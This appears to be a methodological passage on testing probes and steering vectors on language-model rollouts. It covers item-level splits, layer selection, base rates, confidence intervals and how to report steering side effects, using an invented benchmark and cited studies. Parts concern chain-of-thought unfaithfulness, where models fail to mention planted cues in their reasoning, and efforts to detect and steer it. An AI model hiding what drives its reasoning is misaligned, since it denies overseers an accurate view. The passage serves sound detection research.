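A probe or steering vector needs to be tested on rollouts that weren't used to build it. This is harder after filtering, because the same few questions often supply many rollouts and the test set may be quite different from the population where the probe will be used.

### Splitting by item

Two rollouts on the same item share a question, and their activations encode much of the question's content. If one rollout is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe can score well by identifying the question and predicting its usual outcome.

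Suppose half of the 200 hard items in the invented benchmark had a pass rate of 0.50 and the other half 0.90, which leaves the average at 0.70. Suppose also that the researcher drew many rollouts on each item and split them at random into training and test sets. A probe that had memorised every item's pass rate would reach an AUROC of 0.74 on the test rollouts. Its AUROC would fall to 0.5 on new questions, because it had learned nothing about errors.

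The researcher should therefore assign whole items to the training or test set, and keep closely related items in the same set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of MGSM, which contains 2,500 mathematics questions but only 250 distinct problems, each in several languages. A random split of the 2,500 questions would put nearly every problem in both sets.

Planted cues create the same risk. Nguyen and colleagues put about two thirds of the items in the training set and one third in the test set, separately for each combination of model, benchmark and cue. With one rollout per item, no question was in both sets within a combination. But if the splits differed between cues, a probe trained on one cue and tested on another could be tested on questions it had seen in training. Any such overlap doesn't seem to have helped the probes trained on all four cues together,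 which scored below 0.60. Assigning each question to the training or test set once, and keeping that assignment for every cue and model, prevents the overlap.

A single split also wastes errors when there are few of them. Holding out a third of the invented benchmark leaves about 25 errors for testing. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the items into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until each group has been tested on once. All 76 errors contribute to the test result.

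In their experiment with activations taken from chains of thought, Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all the activations from a question in the same fold. They balanced the classes in the training folds by discarding examples, but tested on every activation in the remaining fold, at its natural class ratio. They rescaled the activations using the average and spread from the training folds only.

### Choosing layers, filters and cutoffs without the test set

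If a researcher tries 40 layers and reports the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. Nguyen and colleagues chose their layers this way and acknowledge the weakness. This choice also affects their steering results, because they added the steering vectors at the same layers.

By a rough calculation, the AUROC of a probe that had learned nothing would have a standard error of about 0.05 on a GPQA test set of about 137 rollouts, split evenly between the classes. The best of ten such independent probes would score 0.58 on average, and the best of 40 would score 0.61. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so probes on 40 layers are equivalent to far fewer than 40 independent probes. Still, the lowest GPQA score was 0.61, and luck could account for much of its margin above 0.5.

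The chosen layers also varied a lot. For Gemma-3 12B on GPQA, they were 15, 12, 7 and 41 for the four cues. The cues may have different best layers, or the choice may reflect noise in small test sets. Either way, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, comparing GPQA with MMLU also means comparing two layers.

Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided this problem when they chose the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights. They used nested cross-validation:

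1. Set aside one of the five folds for testing.
2. For each of eight penalty values, train on three of the other four folds and score the probe on the fourth. Repeat until each of the four has been the scoring fold.
3. Pick the penalty with the highest average AUROC, and retrain on all four folds.
4. Score the fold that was set aside, then start again with the next one.

The same procedure works for layers, but Mehrafarin and Konstas reported three late layers in full and used the middle one for their main results. The layers' average AUROCs were 0.819, 0.836 and 0.838 on LLaMA 3.1 8B, and between 0.794 and 0.796 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Picking the best layer afterwards would have added at most 0.002, so readers can see that the result doesn't depend on that choice.

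A researcher with only one training set can hold back part of it for validation. Zhao and colleagues used their training and validation questions to choose the range of layers, then tested the probe on 300 other medical questions and a biology benchmark.

If a researcher tries several pass-rate bands for filtering items and keeps the one with the best test AUROC, they have fitted the band to the test set. It is safer to choose the band on the training items and then apply it unchanged to the test items, using separate rollouts for selection and labelling.

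The cutoff for raising an alarm should also come from validation data. When errors are scarce, the chosen cutoff may perform differently on the test set. Catching 12 of 15 validation errors gives a recall (the share of errors caught) of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 55% to 93%. The researcher should keep the cutoff fixed and report its recall on the test set, even if it is no longer 80%.

### The same probe at different base rates

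Consider a probe that catches 80% of errors and also raises an alarm on 10% of correct rollouts. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are real errors. If r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of rollouts that are incorrect, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The probe's precision is 0.89 on a balanced test set but 0.40 on the full invented benchmark, where 7.6% of rollouts are incorrect. On the full benchmark, it flags about 61 of the 76 incorrect rollouts but also flags 92 correct ones.

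| Share incorrect | Accuracy | Accuracy if every rollout is labelled correct | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 7.6% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

Accuracy rises as the probe becomes less useful, and at 7.6% it is already lower than the accuracy of labelling every rollout as correct. Balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on incorrect rollouts and its accuracy on correct ones, stays at 0.85 throughout. AUROC wouldn't change either. Both are good for comparing probes across test sets with different class ratios, but neither indicates how many alarms a person would have to check to find each real error.

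The table assumes that r and f are the same in every population. Discarding rollouts at random from one class doesn't change them on average, but filtering by difficulty does. A probe that flags every hard item would catch 79% of the errors on the full benchmark, with a false-alarm rate of 15%. On the hard items alone, both rates would be 100%. A researcher therefore can't use the formula to calculate a probe's precision on the whole benchmark from a test on hard items alone, and needs to test the probe on unfiltered items instead.

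There is rarely a reason to balance a test set. Discarding correct rollouts, even at random, makes the estimated false-alarm rate less certain. If 76 correct rollouts are kept and 8 of them set off an alarm, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 5% to 19%. At the natural base rate and a recall of 80%, precision could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.55. If all 924 are kept and 92 set off an alarm, the range narrows to 0.35 to 0.45.

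A precision–recall curve shows precision at each level of recall as the cutoff changes, and the area under it (PR AUC) summarises it in one number. A probe that guesses has a PR AUC close to the share of errors, rather than the 0.5 it would have for AUROC. Zhao and colleagues reported both measures because their classes were unequal. With Qwen2.5-7B, their probe had nearly the same AUROC on the medical questions (0.74) as on the biology questions (0.73), but its PR AUC was 0.57 on the first and 0.43 on the second, probably because errors were rarer in biology. One of their simple baselines ranked the biology steps no better than chance and had a PR AUC of 0.22, which suggests that about a fifth of those steps were wrong.

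AUROC and PR AUC can also rank probes differently. On the same medical questions, a rival probe had a slightly lower AUROC than the paper's own probe (0.735 against 0.739) but a higher PR AUC (0.585 against 0.567). Because PR AUC depends on the base rate, it is only useful for comparing probes on the same test set, and a researcher who reports it should also give the share of errors.

The researcher also has to measure calibration at the natural base rate. Expected calibration error can be low there even when the probe is poorly calibrated on its alarms, because most rollouts are correct and get a low error probability. Suppose the probe overstated the chance of an error by 20 percentage points on each of its 153 alarms and was perfectly calibrated on the other 847 rollouts. Its expected calibration error would be only 0.03. The researcher should therefore also compare predicted and actual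 error rates among the alarms alone.

### Confidence intervals when errors are few

The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an approximate standard error for an AUROC from the two class sizes. Writing A for the AUROC, n₁ for the number of positives and n₀ for the number of negatives, it is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Q₁ estimates the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. The 95% interval is A ± 1.96 SE. Since the aim here is to find errors, incorrect rollouts count as the positives, and a higher score means that an error is more likely.

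| Incorrect test rollouts | Correct test rollouts | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 250 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| 25 | 308 | 0.64 to 0.86 |
| 76 | 924 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| 135 | 135 | 0.69 to 0.81 |

The first and last rows both have 270 rollouts, but the interval is more than twice as wide when only 20 are incorrect. Adding correct rollouts to the first row without limit would narrow it only from ±0.127 to ±0.124. The second and third rows compare a single split of the invented benchmark with five-fold cross-validation. (The third interval is probably a little too narrow, because it combines scores from five different probes.)

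Hanley and McNeil's expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular shape for the distribution of scores, and the resulting interval depends on which class counts as positive. If correct rollouts were the positives, the first interval would be 0.66 to 0.84. Anyone reporting such an interval should say which class they treated as positive and shouldn't read much into the second decimal place.

Simple shares, such as recall, need a different interval. The usual one is the share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the truth 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse.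 If a probe catches 20 errors out of 20, this interval has no width at all. They recommend the Wilson interval, which gives 84% to 100% in that case, or a simple Bayesian one. For 16 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 58% to 92%. (The intervals for recall and false-alarm rates above are also Wilson intervals.)

All of these formulas treat rollouts as independent. Miller shows that this can go badly wrong when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error was 1.34 points after allowing for the groups and 0.44 without. The same applies to repeated rollouts on one item, as it did for the difference of means. If x is an item's pass rate, σ² the variance of a single rollout's outcome on that item and K the number of rollouts per item, the variance of the average over n items is

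(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

More rollouts shrink only the second term. On the invented benchmark, ten rollouts per item estimate the 7.6% error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. Treating the 10,000 rollouts as independent would give 0.5 percentage points.

The simplest way to allow for this in an AUROC is to resample whole questions. The researcher draws questions at random with replacement, includes all rollouts of each one drawn, recalculates the AUROC, and repeats this several thousand times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions instead of individual paraphrases for the same reason. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

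However, this kind of resampling, known as bootstrapping, doesn't solve the problem of a small sample. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against using them for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and his software reports no statistics below 15. Most of this evidence concerns average scores rather than AUROCs, but there is no reason to expect the intervals to be more reliable for an AUROC with a dozen errors. With so few errors, listing them with their probe scores is more informative than reporting an interval.

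Comparing two probes on the same test set requires a confidence interval for the difference between their AUROCs. Some rollouts are easy for both probes and others are hard for both, so much of the noise cancels when the researcher recalculates both AUROCs on each resampled set and subtracts one from the other. The probes' separate intervals can overlap even when one probe is reliably better. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired comparison to any number of language models, but for average scores rather than AUROCs. It uses a single statistical model with a separate effect for each question.

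### Reporting what steering breaks as well as what it fixes

A steering vector can change some rollouts for the better and others for the worse. Let u be the share of rollouts without the wanted behaviour before steering, r the share of those that gain it, and s the share of the others that lose it. The net change is

ur − (1 − u)s

*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026) reports recovery rates of up to 46%, with collateral effects below 5%. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the recovery rate covers only rollouts that were unfaithful before steering, so it corresponds to r. They instead report the net change over all rollouts.

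The two measures can give very different impressions of the same vector. For Gemma-3 12B with the professor cue, Nguyen and colleagues' figures allow a comparison:

| | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Test rollouts | 139 | 160 |
| Started mentioning the cue (share of all) | 22% | 29% |
| Stopped mentioning it (share of all) | 16% | 3% |
| Net change, in points | +6 | +26 |
| 95% interval for the net change | −4 to +16 | +18 to +34 |
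| Recovery among rollouts that hadn't mentioned it | about 49% | about 76% |
| Loss among rollouts that had | about 29% | about 5% |

On GPQA, the net change could be zero even though the recovery rate of 49% is slightly higher than the 46% that Occhipinti and colleagues report. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the experiments may define an unfaithful rollout differently. Still, the GPQA column shows that a recovery rate means little unless the losses are also reported. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar point about vectors that disturb the reasoning without pushing it in any particular direction. Such vectors produce many changes both ways.

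The net change also depends on how common the behaviour was before steering. With a recovery rate of 46% and a loss rate of 5%, steering would add about 20 percentage points if half the rollouts lacked the behaviour, but almost nothing if only a tenth lacked it.

When a model nearly always succeeds, testing a vector only on the failures can miss a drop in overall accuracy. On the invented benchmark, a vector that fixed 30% of the 76 failures would correct about 23 rollouts, but it would lower overall accuracy if it also broke more than 2.5% of the 924 correct ones.

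The rerun of the 76 failed items showed that a vector with no effect would appear to fix most of them through random variation alone. The researcher will see the matching losses, where right answers turn wrong, only by also rerunning the items the model first got right. Even with greedy decoding, any disturbance to the activations can flip answers close to the border, so the researcher should also report the gains and losses from a shuffled-label vector of the same length.

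The interval for a net change comes from the differences between paired rollouts. If c is the share of all rollouts that gain the behaviour, l is the share that lose it, and n is the number of pairs, the standard error is √((c + l − (c − l)²) / n). On GPQA the standard error is 5.2 points, mostly because many rollouts gained the behaviour and many others lost it.

Selection can create apparent side effects as well as apparent benefits. Nguyen and colleagues found that steering raised the share of looping or incoherent output by two to three points on average. They had kept only items on which the unsteered output was coherent, so steering had little room to improve coherence, and any disturbance would tend to reduce it. Some of the increase may come from that filter. Running the steered model on the discarded items would show how many of them became coherent.

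Items the method can't be applied to should also stay in the denominator. Mehrafarin and Konstas needed at least one helpful activation per question to build their directions. For LLaMA, 350 of the 9,120 questions had none, and they counted these as incorrect. Leaving them out would have raised the average accuracy of 85% by three or four points.

Many steering results also depend on labels from a language model judge, which may make different mistakes on steered and unsteered text. Nguyen and colleagues used one judge and didn't check its labels against human ones. Arawjo shows that significance tests on raw judge scores can produce false findings even when the judge agrees well with human raters. He proposes having people label a random subset, using those labels to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the result. His software requires at least 15 human labels, and more will give a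 better correction.

### Counts after every filter

A table of what remained after each step shows readers which population the final result describes. Suppose the researcher with the invented benchmark splits the items 70/30 and draws ten rollouts on each item. They keep items with three to eight correct rollouts and draw ten new rollouts on those. They then keep only the items with a wrong direct answer, 60% of those left in this example, and choose one matched pair per item for training.

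| Step | Training items | Correct | Incorrect | Test items | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by item, ten rollouts each | 700 | 6,468 | 532 | 300 | 2,772 | 228 |
| Three to eight correct out of ten, then new rollouts | 128 | 921 | 359 | 55 | 396 | 154 |
| Direct answer wrong | 77 | 553 | 217 | 33 | 237 | 93 |
| One matched pair per item | 71 | 71 | 71 | – | – | – |

These are expected counts. The dashes are there because the test set doesn't need balancing. A real table should also have a column for rollouts with no valid answer and another for the mix of items. Here, easy items make up 80% of the first row and about 7% of the second.

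The number of questions matters as much as the number of rollouts. The last test set has 93 incorrect rollouts. If these were independent, an AUROC of 0.75 would have an interval of about ±0.06. But they come from at most 33 questions, and if repeated rollouts on a question added no information, the interval would be about ±0.12. The real uncertainty lies somewhere between the two.

Others can recalculate all of this if the data are published with one row per rollout, listing the item's identifier, the label, the probe score and any filter that removed the rollout. Software such as *evalci* (2026) works from per-item tables like this.

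Four checks then show how far the result depends on the selection:

- Relax the filter and repeat the analysis. Widening the band from three to eight correct rollouts to two to nine would raise the number of items from about 183 to 340, and the share of easy items from 7% to 43%. If the vector's direction or the probe's AUROC changes sharply, the result probably belongs to the narrower set of questions.
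- Change the random seed and redo the selection and the split. About 144 of the 183 items would pass the same filter a second time, but almost none of the 13 easy ones would. For steering, the researcher can also compare two unsteered runs that differ only in their seed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a test of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model, where any apparent effect must be false.
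- Run the shuffled-label control, shuffling within groups that might explain the result. Mehrafarin and Konstas suspected that their probes could simply detect how far along the chain of thought an activation came from, so they shuffled labels among activations at the same position. On LLaMA, the average AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.552, so position explained only a small part of the score.
- Test at the natural base rate. The first row of the table already provides the data, with 3,000 rollouts on 300 unfiltered test items. The researcher can run the finished probe on these and report its precision, its recall and the number of alarms per 1,000 rollouts, next to the AUROC on the filtered set.
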